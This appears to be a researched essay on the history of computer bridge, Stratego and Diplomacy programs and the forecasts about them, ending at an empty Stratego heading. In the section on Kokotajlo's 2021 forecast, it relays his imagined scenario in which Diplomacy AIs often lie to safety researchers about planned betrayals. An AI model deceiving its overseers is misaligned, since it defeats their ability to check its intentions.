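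Ginsberg also compared GIB's play with records from human world and national championships, counting how often a declarer turned a makeable contract into an unmakeable one. The error rates were similar at each stage of the deal, and a comparison of defensive play gave much the same result. However, GIB's record came from playing against itself, and the count did not account for human declarers setting the defenders difficult problems.

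GIB was clearly the strongest program at the 1998 computer championship. It won every match in the preliminary round, beat Bridge Baron in the semifinal and then beat Q-plus Bridge by 181 IMPs to 118 in the final. Whittaker (1998), in *The 1998 World Computer Bridge Championships*, says the final was 54 deals long, while Ginsberg says 64. The margin of 63 IMPs is about one and a half standard deviations for either length, so the final alone is weak evidence of GIB's superiority, but it is consistent with GIB's other results that week. Whittaker, who had helped write the rival program Blue Chip Bridge, reports that Hans Leber, who wrote Q-plus Bridge, thought GIB had gained many of its IMPs in the auction, where nobody had expected it to be superior.

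GIB's bidding combined about 3,000 hand-written rules with simulation. For each candidate bid, it dealt sample hands, used the rules to project the rest of the auction, and calculated the double-dummy score of the final contract. Whittaker gives an example in which GIB raised to a nine-trick contract with a hand on which his own program passed, because GIB had evaluated what the hand could do and not just counted its high cards. But simulation also magnified mistakes in the rules. If the rules contained a foolish response to a bid of seven diamonds, an ordinary program would seldom run into the error because the bid is rare. GIB would make the bid often, because its projections showed the opponents responding foolishly every time, which real opponents did not do.

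A separate contest at the same championship compared the programs' bidding with results from world-class human play on 20 hands. A score of zero meant contracts as good as those the experts had reached. GIB scored +2 IMPs, and Blue Chip Bridge was second with -30 according to Whittaker, or -35 according to Ginsberg. In the 2000 contest GIB scored +9. Since the standard deviation over 20 deals is about 25 IMPs, both of GIB's scores are consistent with expert bidding or with something weaker. Ginsberg wrote that GIB had been lucky to get situations that its rules covered, and that its bidding "deteriorates drastically" in unfamiliar ones.

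The match against Mahmood and Rosenberg in July 1998 tested all of GIB's skills together, but it lasted only 14 deals. GIB lost by 6.4 IMPs. In one of its better moments, two copies of GIB were defending against Rosenberg, who needed ten tricks with hearts as trumps. They forced him to lead from the dummy at the wrong time, which turned their jack of trumps into a winner, and he finished two tricks short.

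The standard deviation over 14 deals is about 21 IMPs, so the match is almost no evidence of how the two sides compared. Within two standard deviations, the result is consistent with GIB being anywhere from 3.4 IMPs a deal worse than its opponents to 2.5 better. That range runs from much weaker than an average club player to by far the best player in history. Ginsberg thought GIB had been luckier than its opponents.

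GIB did less well in a longer test, in which early versions played thousands of deals on OKbridge, an internet club with about 15,000 members, and ranked close to the club's average. Ginsberg points out that these versions lacked several later improvements, including achievable sets. But the gain of 0.1 IMPs a deal from achievable sets would not have turned an average player into an expert.

These results support Ginsberg's claim for declarer play, where GIB had held its own against leading experts, but the claim overstated GIB's strength at the complete game. Partners who bid to the wrong contract lose points however well they play the cards, and Ginsberg himself judged GIB's bidding "not yet of expert caliber".

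In 2001 he described GIB as roughly on schedule to meet Martel's prediction that it would be the best player in the world in about 2003, but by then it was not even the leading program. Whittaker's 1998 forecast was more cautious and more accurate. He expected computers to overtake the best human declarers at technical play before long, but people to stay ahead for a while because of bidding and deception.

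### Jack and WBridge5

The official history of the World Computer-Bridge Championship records GIB's second title in January 2000 but does not list GIB as a winner or losing finalist after that. Meadowlark Bridge won the next championship later the same year, by two IMPs. It had finished last of eight in January, which shows how much luck these events involved.

The Dutch program Jack then won four championships in a row, from 2001 to 2004. Its main rival was WBridge5, by the French programmer Yves Costel. Of the 18 championships from 2001 to 2018, Jack won ten, WBridge5 six and Shark Bridge two. Many finals were too close to show which program was better. Jack beat WBridge5 by one IMP in 2002, and WBridge5 won the 2016 final by 162 to 156 over 64 deals. Luck typically accounts for 44 IMPs in a match of that length. However, luck is very unlikely to explain how two programs won 16 of the 18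 titles.

Nearly all of the leading programs used some version of GIB's approach. In its report on the 2003 championship, The New York Times said that most relied on simulations in both bidding and play. Alvin Levy (2005) described a mixture of written rules and simulation in *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship*.

Some of the deals at the 2005 event came from the Bermuda Bowl, the world team championship, so Levy also compared the programs with human experts. On one deal, all six programs tried to make ten tricks with spades as trumps, and only one took fewer than nine. Human declarers with spades as trumps took only eight tricks at seven of 15 tables. On another deal, two of the six programs bid to at least 12 tricks, close to the proportion among the humans. These comparisons are encouraging but loose, because Levy discusses only four deals and the human declarers faced human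 defenders.

Matches against people suggested that the best programs could now trouble strong players. In April and May 2005, the team behind Jack arranged matches of 28 deals against seven strong Dutch pairs. IMP's *Humans versus Jack (4)* (2006) reports that Jack did well in the first six matches but less well in the last, against the several-time Dutch champions Bart Nab and Gert-Jan Paulissen. An earlier instalment, *Humans versus Jack (3)* (2005), acknowledged that Jack's play had always suffered from occasional lapses and that its opponents had almost no experience of playing a computer. The seven matches total only 196 deals, too few to distinguish an expert from the best in the world.

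The weak points of bridge programs had changed little since GIB. Levy still named bidding and defence, and thought that simulations were harder to program for a defender than for the declarer because a defender cannot see their partner's hand. Alder (2009) reported in *Jack Gets Bragging Rights in Computer Battle* that WBridge5 bid a hopeless contract in the 2009 final and later gave away a trick in defence.

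Computers became many times faster over these two decades, which allowed larger samples, but a larger sample does not correct strategy fusion. In the example with the missing queen, averaging over 50 deals or 50,000 gives the same wrong answer of 13 tricks, because the error is in the value assigned to each deal. Ginsberg had found before the 1998 par contest that extra thinking time gave GIB little or no improvement.

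Cazenave and Ventos were still working on the problem in 2019. Their algorithm records which layouts each plan would win in, much as Ginsberg's did, but it can stop at any point and still suggest a card. They write that WBridge5, then the reigning champion, used the same sampling method as GIB, and that bridge programs in general were "still not superhuman".

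## What was expected of Stratego and Diplomacy before 2022

Hardly anyone predicted when programs would succeed at Stratego or Diplomacy, whereas forecasters set several dates for bridge, most of which were missed. Stratego and Diplomacy attracted fewer programmers than bridge, and most of the evidence of what people expected comes from how well the early programs played and from remarks by the few people who worked on them.

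### Early Stratego programs

The Computer Stratego World Championship began in 2007. The program Probe, by Imer Satz, won it in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and *Starting points for improvement in Stratego programming* (Wolf, 2018) still called Probe the champion program. Han Wolf was trying to write his own Stratego program and reviewed what others had tried.

Most academic programs searched through possible moves, as chess programs do. Wolf explains that this worked badly because players win or lose material only when pieces fight, and a piece usually has to cross several empty squares first. A piece in the front row needs at least six steps to reach the enemy's back row, or 11 moves counting the opponent's replies. Most of these programs looked no more than six moves ahead, too few to show what such an advance could gain. Hidden pieces left even less time for looking ahead, because a program had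 to allow for every rank that an unknown piece might hold. Probe reduced the problem by examining which paths across the board were free in the positions it searched.

In his 2007 thesis, Vincent de Boer, a computer science student at Delft University of Technology, described Invincible, a program that chose its moves from plans instead of a search tree. A plan lets a player look far ahead without calculating each step. For example, once the enemy Spy is gone, no enemy piece can attack the Marshal and survive, so a player can decide to hunt weaker pieces with it for the next 20 moves. Delta's *Stratego, the art of war* reports that de Boer won the world championship that same year in a field of 45 players. Wolf thought that only someone with de Boer's knowledge of the game could have written such a program. He also thought that purely rule-based programs had a serious handicap, because the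 rules captured only part of how a person thinks and were hard to maintain.

It was also hard to express knowledge of the game in numbers. Wolf compared the values five authors had given the pieces, with the Marshal set at 100. Their values for the General ranged from 50 to 90, and for a Bomb from 5 to 150. Wolf then measured how much material each rank had won in about a million fights, from some 29,000 games on the website Gravon. By that measure the Spy was worth 95, as much as the General, but none of the five had put the Spy above 50.

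Jeroen Mets tried sampling possible positions at random, much as GIB did in bridge, but Wolf reports that this made Mets's program only slightly stronger. Unlike a bridge deal, a Stratego game is too long for a program to solve to the end, so the program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Schuyler Smith also made a small improvement by training a neural network.

Experienced human players could beat all these programs. In a 2022 comment published by Perolat and colleagues, De Boer said he had never heard of a program, presumably including his own, that came close to winning a match against an experienced human. Perolat and colleagues wrote that existing methods barely reached amateur level, while Robert (2023), in *Conception of an AI for the game Stratego*, put most programs a little above it.

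Thomas Robert wrote a Stratego program for his master's thesis and found it hard to tell whether a change had helped. Even a carefully designed evaluation gave many positions almost the same score. He also had to study long games move by move to see whether the program was behaving as he intended. These difficulties would have slowed anyone working alone, as most Stratego programmers did.

### Early Diplomacy programs

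In the late 1980s, Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem built Diplomat, a program that both negotiated and moved its units. They divided its work among modules named after parts of a government, including a prime minister, a foreign office and a military headquarters. They reported that Diplomat consistently played better than human players. The significance of this result depends on how good those players were, and later researchers did not treat negotiation in Diplomacy as a solved problem.

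In the early 2000s, hobbyists created the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment, or DAIDE, a protocol that let programs play one another over a network. It included a small artificial language for negotiation. To suggest peace between France and England, a program sent codes for "propose", "peace" and the two countries. Programs therefore did not need to understand English, but they could discuss only what the language had codes for. Albert, by Jason van Hal, was the best known of the strong DAIDE programs. In 2019, *No Press Diplomacy* introduced a neural network, trained on records of human games, that overtook Albert in games without messages.

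DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* took the idea of a restricted language further, describing programs that offer each other contracts for a joint plan of action. The programs simulate how the game might go under each contract and choose between contracts with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If one contract would gain each side 4 points and another would gain them 7 and 2, they choose the first, because 4 × 4 is more than 7 × 2, even though the second has the larger total. In the basic version the programs had to keep their agreements, so they could not betray each other by breaking them.

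Programs improved faster at no-press Diplomacy, in which players send no messages. SearchBot, the program from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), played anonymously on the site webDiplomacy and ranked in the top 2 per cent of players, according to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from November 2022. The post also says that DeepMind had "solved" the no-press game in 2020, but a reader objected that DeepMind's paper did not claim even human-level play. SearchBot's result alone shows that by the end of 2020 the larger remaining obstacle was negotiation in ordinary language.

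### Expert tables and forecasting sites

Neither Stratego nor Diplomacy appears in the 1990 and 2002 tables of expert predictions that Hsu reproduces. According to Hsu, the 2002 study covered two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. That definition excludes Stratego, which has hidden ranks, and Diplomacy, which has seven players and simultaneous orders. However, the forecasters did not apply it strictly, since both tables included bridge and Scrabble, which also involve hidden information. The 1990 table covered the games at that year's Computer Olympiad, so Stratego and Diplomacy may be missing because the Olympiad did not include them. These experts therefore left no forecast to check for either game, but the omission is not evidence that they thought the games especially hard.

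Diplomacy did appear on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, in *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022). The question opened on 13 July 2022, four months before Meta announced CICERO. It was about superhuman play, a higher standard than CICERO's makers claimed to have reached. A program can match good human players for years before it is clearly better than the best of them, so a late forecast for superhuman play is compatible with an early one for human-level play.

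Forecasts that people made after Meta announced CICERO in November 2022 also cannot show what they had expected before it. An earlier version of the Metaculus question on superhuman Diplomacy had 98 forecasters and a median date of 4 December 2026, with the middle half of the forecast between October 2025 and September 2028. By late 2025, the question had 101 forecasters and a median of 11 July 2027, so three years after the CICERO announcement they still expected superhuman play to be in the future.

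### What researchers said beforehand

Wolf's September 2018 review gives the most detailed expectations for Stratego from before DeepNash. He wrote that master-level play was "unattainable" with the standard techniques in the literature. He set no date and allowed that new techniques might succeed. But he thought that real progress would depend on programs with extensive knowledge of the game, and that writing one that played reasonably well would probably take him many years.

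Academic researchers preferred general methods that did not rely on knowledge of one game, and he thought this left them only a few untried options. These were probably self-learning or Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of simulated games to decide which moves to examine further. He thought companies were unlikely to do the work because the return on investment would be too small. He therefore expected progress to depend on interested individuals.

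Less than four years later, DeepMind had a program that had learned Stratego from scratch by playing against itself. Wolf had named self-learning as a possibility, but he was wrong about the need for expert knowledge and about who would pay. His commercial reasoning was sensible, since few people would buy a stronger Stratego program, but DeepMind had a different motive. Perolat and colleagues wanted methods for making decisions with limited information in other settings, such as managing traffic, and used Stratego to test one.

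In *AI for Stratego*, his Utrecht University thesis, Schoenmakers (2021) described poor results from existing programs based on minimax, the chess method that assumes each side will choose its best reply. This supports Wolf's view that the usual search methods were failing, but Schoenmakers did not predict when somebody would do better.

DeepMind researchers chose Diplomacy because it mixes cooperation and competition. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* contrasts it with Go, poker and StarCraft, where programs had made rapid progress but two players simply oppose each other. EnterpriseAM's *AI is learning to play Diplomacy* quotes one of the researchers, Andrea Tacchetti, calling a game of seven players who move simultaneously "a qualitatively different problem".

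In February 2021, an interviewer asked another of these researchers, Yoram Bachrach, how close AI was to playing Diplomacy with negotiation in natural language. He answered that this would need progress in "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want, and in how programs communicate their preferences, goals and plans. He said the work was exciting, "but these are early days" (interview reproduced in Fanatical Futurist, 2021).

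Bachrach was well placed to judge, and he spoke 21 months before Meta announced CICERO. He gave no date, so his answer should not be counted as a failed prediction. "Early days" suggests that he did not expect success within a year or two, but someone who expected it within five years could also have said it.

### Kokotajlo's prediction for 2025

The clearest dated prediction for either game comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, is an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. Its entry for 2025 begins with a milestone reached after years of gradual progress: "AIs can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts."

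He evidently meant Diplomacy with negotiation. In his story, a million players rush to a website for "conversations with a point", which they find more exciting than talking to ordinary chatbots. SearchBot had also already done well without messages, so human-level no-press play would have made little sense as a milestone for 2025.

Kokotajlo also described how developers would build the program. They would start with a very large transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trained on several kinds of data such as text and images. It would be one part of what he called a bureaucracy, a system in which several neural networks pass work to one another. The developers would then train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to better results in the game. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted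 the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo compared the bureaucracy to current systems in which one AI agent calls on another and a third reviews the work.

Developers would also need people for the system to play against, because a program that learned only from games with other programs might become good at exploiting their habits and do badly against humans. In Kokotajlo's story, the developers therefore build an attractive Diplomacy website so that the system can play large numbers of people. Safety researchers are also interested, because they can ask the programs whether they intend to betray somebody and then compare the answers with what the programs do. The programs often lie, and nobody minds because lying is part of Diplomacy.

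In the story, developers in 2026 use the technology from Diplomacy to build AI assistants, which combine a language model's general knowledge with a game program's ability to pursue a goal. Kokotajlo told Collier he had chosen Diplomacy because it seemed like a game a language model might be able to play. He also said he had been wrong about how assistants would be developed. Companies had trained their models on mathematics, programming and web research instead of games like Diplomacy.

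His method limits how firmly anyone can grade his predictions. He wrote the most plausible account he could of 2022, assumed it was true, then wrote 2023, and so on. He gave no probability for the Diplomacy milestone and said he expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contained ten independent claims, each 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 11 per cent (0.8^10).

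The Diplomacy claim can still be judged separately. It gives a game, a level of play and a year, which makes it much more specific than Bachrach's "early days" or Wolf's "many years". It does not define a human expert or specify how many games the program must play, so a borderline result could be disputed. Kokotajlo later wrote in a comment on *What 2026 looks like* that Diplomacy had "happened faster than I expected", which confirms that 2025 was a sincere estimate. But it was one person's estimate, and there is no reason to assume most AI researchers shared it.

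### Surprise remembered afterwards

De Boer, a co-author of the DeepNash paper, recalled in DeepMind's December 2022 announcement that the program's level had surprised him, but that after playing against it he was not surprised when it later ranked among the top three players on Gravon. A company is more likely to publish a flattering comment than an indifferent one. However, his account fits what Wolf and Schoenmakers had written before the result, and he knew both the programs and the human players well, having written Invincible and been world champion. His comment is good evidence that he had not expected so strong a program, though he did not say when he had thought one might arrive.

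Other recollections are weaker evidence. In a discussion of CICERO under the post *On the Diplomacy AI*, one commenter guessed that a few weeks earlier they "may have" given full-press Diplomacy a 30 to 45 per cent chance of success. People who know an outcome tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. The estimate also has no deadline, and a 40 per cent chance would have been a bold forecast for success by the end of 2022 but a fairly pessimistic one for success by 2030.

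In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Perolat and colleagues call Stratego "a grand challenge for the field of AI for decades". Papers that announce a success often describe the problem as famous, and Perolat and colleagues had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it made their result more important. The phrase also contains no forecast. Someone in 2015 could have used it whether they expected a strong Stratego program within five years or only after 50.

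A game can also remain unsolved for decades because few people work on it. Wolf described little academic literature and a task that might be too large for one person. Go programs had attracted far more effort over the same period, so their slow progress was better evidence that the game was hard. Unsolved games produce no papers reporting a program's success, so anyone who relies on such papers will read about a game's difficulty mainly after a program has overcome it.

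Wolf called Stratego an "ultimate challenge" for AI programmers in 2018, which gives the phrase some earlier support. He had no success to promote, which makes him a more credible source, but he was one enthusiast writing about his own hobby. The second half of Perolat and colleagues' sentence, about existing programs barely reaching amateur level, is more useful because others could check it, and most of them broadly agreed.

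When Meta AI (2022) introduced CICERO on 22 November 2022, it cited Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go and Pluribus at poker, and called its own result a breakthrough. People had published forecasts about computer chess and Go long before computers won at either game. For Diplomacy with negotiation, the closest equivalent is Kokotajlo's sentence from 2021.

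## The 2022 claim that a program beat bridge champions, and bridge since

In March 2022, eight world champions played bridge against robots for two days at the NukkAI Challenge in Paris, and a program called NooK scored better than they did as declarer with the same cards. The French company NukkAI had built NooK and organised the event. Several headlines announced that a computer had beaten the world's best bridge players, although the result concerned only declarer play, in which GIB had already competed well against leading experts in 1998.

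### The NukkAI Challenge

Brogan's article from Imperial College London, *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, reports that the champions played 800 deals between them, in 80 sets of ten. On each deal the champion was declarer against two robot defenders, both copies of WBridge5, the six-time computer champion. NooK then played the same deals against the same robots.

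The organisers skipped the auction and set every contract at three no trumps, so the declarer always needed nine tricks without a trump suit. NooK never had to bid, defend or cooperate with a partner, and it never played at the same table as a human.

NooK won 67 of the 80 sets. The Telegraph's *How AI Learned to Win at Bridge* gives the final totals as 6,147 for NooK and 5,238 for the champions, a lead of about 17 per cent. Luck can't plausibly explain this. If the two sides had been equally good, NooK would have won about 40 sets on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 67 wins is six standard deviations above that average.

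The result also suggests progress since GIB's 12th place in the 1998 par contest, although the two scores are not directly comparable. Whittaker had predicted that year that computers would soon overtake the best human declarers at technical play. If NooK's victory counts, he was right about the skill at which computers would first overtake people, but it took 24 years.

### How NooK chose its cards

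*Bridge to Explainable AI*, an account of the contest, says that NukkAI did not reveal how NooK worked, and offers only a guess. But the company's researchers had already published papers on parts of the problem. Vanian (2022) drew on these papers in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* and described the approach as neurosymbolic, meaning it combined neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, with older methods that use explicit rules.

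The rules came from probabilistic logic programming, in which each rule has a probability. *Reducing incompleteness in the game of Bridge using PLP* (Li, Thépaut and Ventos, 2020) used this method to work out what a defender's opening lead reveals about the hidden cards. A rule might give the chance that a defender leads a low card from a suit headed by an honour (a high card such as the king).

A programmer can write such rules by hand, but a program can also learn them from examples. Brogan says that NooK used one such learning method, probabilistic inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton and his group at Imperial had developed over twenty years.

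Such rules allow a program to give more weight to sampled deals that fit the play so far, as GIB had already done. The program still has to choose a card by looking ahead in these deals, and Vanian reports that NukkAI's researchers used a variant of Monte Carlo search for this. Véronique Ventos, a co-founder of NukkAI, had also developed the αμ algorithm with Cazenave to tackle strategy fusion.

The role of the neural networks is the least clear. In other game programs, networks usually estimate how good a position is or suggest which moves to examine more closely, which saves search time. NooK may have used them the same way, but that is a guess.

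### The dispute over the result

Noam Brown, a Meta researcher who had worked on poker programs, objected on Twitter within days. Vanian quotes his two reasons for denying that AI had beaten human champions at bridge. Brown said that NooK did not bid, which he called the hardest part of the game, and that it played only against a fixed program, which is a much easier opponent than adaptable humans. He concluded that "Bridge remains an unsolved challenge for A.I." and said a team that really did beat the world champions should get fair recognition.

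His first objection is correct. NooK used only one of the three main skills in bridge, declarer play, and did no bidding or defending. The contest was also a narrow test of declarer play. With no auction, neither NooK nor the champions could draw conclusions from the opponents' bids, which is a large part of a declarer's work. And since every contract was at no trumps, nobody had to decide when to draw the defenders' trumps or how to use their own.

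The objection about fixed opponents is harder to assess, because it depends on how much familiarity with the robots' habits helped NooK. NooK appears to have trained against the same program it faced in Paris. NukkAI's researchers knew WBridge5 well. The World Computer-Bridge Championship website links to a paper that Ventos and her colleague Solène Thépaut wrote with WBridge5's author, Yves Costel, on improving a bridge program.

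Such knowledge can help in a common position. The declarer and dummy have nine cards in a suit, including the ace, king and ten, and the defenders have the queen, the jack and two small cards. The declarer plays the king, and the defender on the right plays the queen. That defender started with either the queen alone, in which case the declarer should finesse against the jack on the left, or both the queen and the jack, in which case the declarer should play the ace.

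The two holdings are about equally likely before the first card appears. But a defender with both the queen and the jack could just as well have played the jack. If defenders choose between them at random, they play the queen from this holding only half the time, so the finesse is nearly a two to one favourite. If the defender is instead a robot that always plays the queen when it has both, a jack must be alone, and the finesse is certain to work. When this robot plays the queen, the two holdings are almost equally likely, and playing the ace is slightly better.

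Knowing this habit raises the declarer's overall success rate in the position from about 65 to 68 per cent. The gain is small, but a robot that plays its low cards by fixed rules gives away information on nearly every trick. If its discards reveal exactly how many cards it holds in each suit, the declarer can often work out which defender is more likely to have a missing queen. Human defenders vary their play and sometimes mislead the declarer on purpose.

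The champions played the same robots, but they had only 100 deals each to learn the robots' habits. Expert players do adapt to robots. In Bridge Base Online's *eBridge Cup 2026* (2025), a video about a contest that people play online with robots, the finalists discuss the robots' tendencies and how they have changed their own style to suit. The finalists include Adam Kaplan, who had just won the Bermuda Bowl. The champions in Paris would probably have done better with a few thousand practice deals against WBridge5.

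It is therefore unknown how much of NooK's lead came from having information about its opponents. NukkAI could have measured this by repeating the contest with human defenders, or with a robot that NooK had not played before. But commentators who went through the deals found some on which NooK's plan was better than the champion's and should have worked against other defenders too.

### NukkAI's case

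NukkAI chose bridge partly because Ventos and her co-founder Jean-Baptiste Fantun thought the game resembled many real decisions, in which several people have to act without all the information (Hwang, 2022, *AI-Powered Robot Beats World Bridge Champions*). The Telegraph reports that Fantun called the defeated champions onto the stage at the end of the contest and told them it was just a game.

Muggleton argued that the result was important because people could follow the reasoning behind NooK's decisions. Brogan quotes him calling it a "fundamental breakthrough" for this kind of AI, which he terms white-box. He contrasted NooK with earlier game programs, which made their choices with neural networks that nobody could interpret. The difference could matter in medicine, where a doctor may need to know why a program suggests a diagnosis before relying on it.

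This is a good reason to be interested in NooK even if the contest proved less than the headlines suggested. A bridge teacher could check a rule about what a low lead means, correct it and teach it to a student. But the score in Paris measured how well NooK played its cards, and a program could have achieved the same score without being able to explain any of its plays. NooK's choices may also have been less transparent than its rules. If a program picks a card because it did best over many sampled deals, a person can read every rule that produced the samples and still not easily see why that card did best. Without a published description of NooK, outsiders could not check this.

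Brogan wrote that NukkAI would apply the same methods to bidding next. Explanations are most useful there, because the rules of bridge require them.

### Why bidding is harder to automate

A player can hold any of about 635 billion hands, and has to describe that hand to a partner using 35 bids, pass, double and redouble. Each bid rules out all the lower ones, so a long description may push the partnership into a contract it cannot make. The opponents are bidding too, often just to leave the partnership fewer bids.

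In a bridge auction, each of the 35 bids either does not occur, or occurs and leads to the next bid after one of 21 patterns of passes, doubles and redoubles. This gives roughly 22^35 possible auctions, or about 10^47 when we allow for how auctions begin and end, which is more than the whole cardplay tree. Nearly all of these auctions are absurd, however, and the greater difficulty is that a bid's value depends entirely on what the partner takes it to mean.

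This can trap programs that learn by changing one player's strategy at a time. Suppose two partners gain an average of 2 points if both use one set of meanings, 3 if both use another, and nothing if they use different sets. Both sets are equilibria. Partners who start with the worse one will never leave it through individual changes, because the first to switch would reduce their average gain from 2 points to nothing.

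Another problem with self-play in bridge is that two copies of a program can settle on meanings for their bids that a person might not recognise. An opening bid of one heart might come to show either a weak hand with long clubs or a strong one with exactly four spades, as long as the other copy knows how to respond. Such a code might be very effective, but the laws of bridge require partners to disclose it to their opponents.

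*A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) explains which signals between partners are legal. Defenders may agree, for example, to lead the 2 from ace-nine-seven-six-two and the 7 from nine-seven-six-two, so that a low card shows an honour. This is legal because the opponents can find out about the agreement and use the information too. Signalling by a sound, a gesture or the way a card faces is illegal even if the players disclose it. A program that bids in a private code uses only legal calls, but its opponents are entitled to know what the calls mean.

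A neural network has no list of what its bids mean to hand over. Its programmers could collect thousands of hands on which it makes a certain bid and describe what they have in common, but the description might be long and have many exceptions. Human experts have this problem too. According to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020), some partnerships keep hundreds of pages of notes on their agreements, which can include ways to ask whether partner holds one specific card. But the experts wrote these agreements in words to begin with.

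Computer championships have dealt with disclosure by sharing information before play starts. Alvin Levy reports that at the 2005 championship developers had to know their opponents' methods in advance. This works when each program follows a written system, but it would be much harder with a program that had developed its own system.

Readable rules are one possible answer. *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (2020) describes an attempt to learn them for one bidding decision. West opens four spades, showing at least seven spades and little high-card strength. North doubles, showing either a good hand with at least three cards in each of the other suits or a very strong hand. East passes, and South has to choose between defending the doubled contract and bidding on. Bridge experts had not agreed on a precise rule for this choice. The researchers generated deals, labelled each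 with the better decision and trained programs to find rules that fitted the labels, while experts checked the results and adjusted the process. A player could explain the resulting rules to an opponent, but they cover only one of the thousands of situations that a complete bidding system has to cover.

### Programs that learned to bid

Most bridge programs got around these difficulties by following a human bidding system. This kept their bids intelligible but limited them, and the written rules have gaps. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a rule against bidding with a certain kind of hand unless it is "strong enough" to double. A human player can judge what that means, but a programmer has to define it exactly.

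*Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described a program that started with no knowledge of bidding, including human systems, and learned from the cards and the resulting scores. It handled only auctions in which the opponents always pass. The 2019 paper covered full auctions, in which both sides bid. Its program used one neural network to estimate the partner's cards and another to choose a bid based on that estimate. It beat WBridge5 by 0.25 IMPs a deal. On Ginsberg's figures, confirming an edge of that size would take about 1,900 deals.

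In *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020), Tian and colleagues addressed the problem of one-sided changes. Their method considers changes to both partners' strategies together, so it can find the better set of meanings in the example above. To limit computation, it calculates the effect of a change only at the decisions where the old and new strategies differ, instead of re-evaluating the entire game.

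Several versions of the program played WBridge5 over 1,000 deals each. One trained by ordinary self-play won by 0.29 IMPs a deal, with a standard error of 0.22. Another, which had used joint search in 1 per cent of its training, for two days, won by 0.44, with a standard error of 0.21. The difference between these two results is smaller than either standard error, so they do not show that joint search helped. The best version won by 0.63 IMPs a deal, nearly three standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that it bid better than WBridge5 under the conditions of the test.

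Four years later, *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reported a margin of 1.24 IMPs a deal over WBridge5. That is a large margin in bridge, nearly the gap between an average club player and an expert. The researchers released their work so that others could reproduce it and compare new programs with something other than WBridge5.

Beating WBridge5 doesn't show that these programs bid better than human experts, because nobody has established how far WBridge5's bidding is from that of the best human pairs. The tests also usually stopped at the end of the auction and scored the final contract by double-dummy analysis, which assumes that the defenders can see all four hands. A pair therefore loses nothing by describing its cards in great detail, whereas defenders at a real table would use that description to choose a better lead. Training with this scoring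 doesn't teach a program when to withhold information.

The partners in these headline results were also copies of the same program. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* is the main attempt to build a program that can bid with other partners. Its program first learned to imitate WBridge5's auctions from a public collection of one million deals, played using Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular with casual partnerships online. It then improved on those auctions through search and further training. Because it started from a system that people know, it could partner WBridge5 or a human as well as a copy of itself, but it had less freedom to invent better methods.

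### Computer bridge up to October 2026

There are few recent results from the official computer championship. The list of champions on its website ends in December 2019, when Micro Bridge beat Synrey Bridge by 120 IMPs to 35 in the final. The margin was much wider than in most earlier finals, and the win ended WBridge5's run of three titles.

An enthusiast in Britain ran a separate series, the Unofficial Computer Bridge Championships, and his notes show that much of the work had little to do with artificial intelligence. In *reflections 2023* (2023), he wrote that he had lost two days to technical problems with four of the robots, and that some of the programs' authors were unhappy with how he had matched their bidding systems. He was in contact with only half of the authors. He postponed the 2024 event, partly because the new rules were difficult to implement, and then stopped running it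 in public. His site was due to close in March 2025.

Lorand Dali's *Bridge Engine* describes BEN, his free bridge program that combines neural networks with a double-dummy solver. People can play against BEN in a web browser, and it can join a table with other robots through a standard protocol. Developers can also use it to analyse deals or as a base for their own programs, which was not possible with WBridge5 because its code is private.

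Language models have also begun to write bridge-playing programs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, describes using them to develop playing methods for various games, including bridge. The resulting bidding and playing rules were tested with and without search. On average across five runs of the bridge experiment, the version with search beat the version without it 60 per cent of the time with the smallest search budget and 72.5 per cent with a budget eight times larger. When the budget was doubled again, the figure was 66.5 per cent, but results varied enough between runs that this may not be a real decline.

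One of the five runs went badly wrong because its bidding rules gave credit for naming a suit and set no limit on how high to go. The program kept bidding until it had promised to win all 13 tricks, then failed to win them. With search added, it beat its own earlier version at least 77.5 per cent of the time, which by itself would have made this look like one of the best runs, but it lost to WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points a deal. For comparison, a successful contract for 12 tricks in spades earns roughly 1,000 to 1,400 points.

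Many people now play most of their bridge with robots. In some online competitions, robots fill the other three seats at each table, and the human players compare their scores on the same deals. NooK and the champions competed in the same way in Paris. The winner of the 2026 eBridge Cup, interviewed in Funbridge's *The Best Deals from the eBridge Cup*, had noticed growing worldwide interest in such competitions. The format's popularity shows that robots are good enough to be useful partners and opponents, but the competitions don't produce results of humans against machines.

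As of October 2026, no program is known to have beaten top human players at the full game of bridge. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* said in 2024 that, to its authors' knowledge, no program had consistently outperformed top human players, and no later match appears to have changed this. The closest to a proper test is still Jack's short series against Dutch pairs in 2005.

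## Stratego from DeepNash in 2022 to Ataraxos in 2025

At the start of 2022, experienced human players could still beat every known Stratego program. In the summer of 2025, a program beat the most successful player in the game's history by 15 wins to one, with four draws. Most of the progress came from two programs. DeepMind tested DeepNash against human players in April 2022, and researchers at American universities later built Ataraxos for a tiny fraction of the cost.

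### Why poker methods did not carry over

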